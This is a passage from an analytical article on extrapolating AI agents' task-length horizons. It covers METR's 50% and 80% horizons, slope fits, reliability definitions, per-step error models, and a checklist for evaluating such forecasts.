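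But the evidence for a real decline is weak. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded METR's original horizons for two models released between those two: 92 and 20 minutes for o3, and 137 and 25 minutes for GPT-5. The implied slopes, 0.91 and 0.81, suggest a steady decline, but METR's fitting mistake had flattened those curves, and Zhao's fits put both slopes above 1. The clearest sign of a decline therefore comes from the strongest models, whose horizons are near the end of the suite. Errors in human times flatten these models' curves most. After Barry's rough correction for those errors, Opus 4.6's slope rises from 0.60 to 0.77, close to the 0.84 that fits all models together. Some readers of the LessWrong post, citing a METR employee, also suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% horizons.

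A shared slope is therefore the best default, but the 99% projection depends heavily on the slope's value. On a log-logistic curve, the agent in the example reaches 99% success on eight-hour tasks after 28 months with the shared slope and after 40 months with Opus 4.6's own slope. The slope could also change over time. If it fell from 0.87 to 0.67 over two years while the 50% horizon kept doubling every four months, the 99% horizon would grow from five minutes to about an hour, compared with five hours if the slope stayed fixed.

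A small rate of careless failures would matter even more. If the agent failed 0.5% of tasks regardless of their length, the 26-month wait on the log-logistic curve would become 31 months. If it failed 1% this way, it would never reach 99% reliability, however long its 50% horizon grew.

### A typical task, a random task and the same task again

Moss's two versions of the 80% horizon, one for a task of average difficulty for its length and one for a task picked at random, also give different dates. With linear growth, the horizon reaches one month in February 2029 for the task of average difficulty and in October 2030 for the random one. The two dates are 11 months apart with quadratic growth and 14 months apart with the power law.

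Moss says the two horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten and that this changes timelines by no more than about a year. But the figures for linear growth imply a difference of twenty months, which at 4.3 months per doubling is a factor of 25. This matches the gap between Moss's two estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

METR's published horizons fall between Moss's figures for the average task and for a random task. For the newest model then on Moss's chart, probably Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa compared METR's 80% horizon of 42 minutes with Moss's 110 minutes for the average task and 5 minutes for a random one. Kwa and Barry consider METR's method closer to the random-task version, while Moss conceded only that it isn't the average-task version. METR's numbers already include much of the effect behind Moss's tenfold reduction, so applying the full reduction to them would count that part twice.

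A customer who runs the same job every week needs a third kind of reliability, which is repeated success on the same task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, it succeeds on 50% of single runs and passes four runs in a row on 35% of tasks. If it had a 50% chance on every task, it would pass four in a row on only 6%.

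In Zhao's model, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row is its 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/k). With a constant hazard (k = 1), that is four times shorter than the 50% horizon. Zhao's median estimate for leading models in the newer data is k = 1.9, which makes it about 2.1 times shorter, so a 16-hour horizon becomes 7.7 hours. At the example's growth rate, agents would get back to 16 hours in just over four months. Reaching 99% reliability on unfamiliar tasks takes much longer, so an operator may do better to look for particular jobs that an agent repeats successfully.

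### From reliable steps to long tasks

Some forecasters start from r, the chance of getting a single step right. With independent steps and no recovery, an agent's horizon at success level q, counted in steps, is

n = ln q / ln r

For 50% success, n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln r.

| Success per step | 50% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

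Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this to explain METR's trend. Error rates typically fall as a power of the compute used, and compute has grown exponentially, so horizons should grow exponentially too. If horizons doubled every four months, the error rate would halve every four months, falling from 1% to 0.125% in a year. Agents in this model have a constant hazard, so their horizons grow at the same rate at every reliability level.

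When an agent can repair its errors, r alone no longer determines its horizon. If an agent errs on 1% of steps, repairing 95% of its errors instead of 90% doubles its 50% horizon, from 693 steps to 1,386, without changing its score on a test of single steps. *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that asking models to reconsider can also spoil correct answers, and recommends counting those cases as well as the repairs. If the agent's reviews repaired 90% of errors but spoiled one in every thousand correct steps, the horizon would fall from 693 steps to about 348.

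The conversion also fails when error rates differ between tasks. Suppose an agent errs on 0.1% of steps in half of its tasks and 1.9% in the other half. Its average error rate of 1% gives a 50% horizon of 69 steps, but the true horizon is about 115. At 10% success, the average gives 229 steps, but the true horizon is about 1,600. At 99% success, both calculations give one step. An average error rate can therefore understate how often agents finish very long tasks, even when it is accurate for short ones.

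Success rates can fall faster or more slowly with task length than they would if agents had a fixed chance of failure per step. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models in 23,392 runs on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. With a fixed chance of failure per step, it would have completed 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. Averaged over all ten models, success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, then rose to 52.1% on the longest, where a fixed chance of failure would have made it fall further.

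Runs on longer tasks also failed sooner. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. If long and short tasks had been equally hard at the start, this share would have stayed about the same. Predictions based on the model's step error rate on short tasks would therefore have overestimated its success on long ones.

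### Checking a forecast

Anyone judging a forecast of this kind can check five things.

- **Range of the data.** Compare the forecast length with the longest tasks that people have actually completed under timed conditions. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to a working year of 2,000 hours. Its authors leave out models with horizons above 16 hours, as METR does, which removes unreliable measurements but can make growth look too slow, because it drops the highest scores. Their uncertainty bands cover the choice of models but not the choice of tasks. More usefully, they fit the trend to older models and check it against newer ones.
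- **Clock.** Find out whether "a month" means 167 working hours of human time, 730 hours of human time or a month of the agent's own running time. Only the first two are task lengths, and they differ by about two doublings.
- **Curve.** A forecast for any success level other than 50% should name its curve and slope, and say whether the slope can change. Recalculating the date with another plausible curve shows how much of the forecast comes from that choice.
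- **Reliability level.** Check whether the stated success rate applies to new tasks picked at random, tasks of average difficulty or repeated runs of one task. A 99% forecast should also allow for failures that don't become rarer on short tasks.
- **Task mix.** METR's older tasks are self-contained, whereas most month-long human projects involve other people. Its newer suite includes work that needs judgement, and METR's researchers did not consider any of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. At four months per doubling, the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps between benchmark extrapolations and real work at OpenAI and Google amount to 20 or 21 months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026, so adding a fixed delay to the benchmark trend may still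 be too optimistic.
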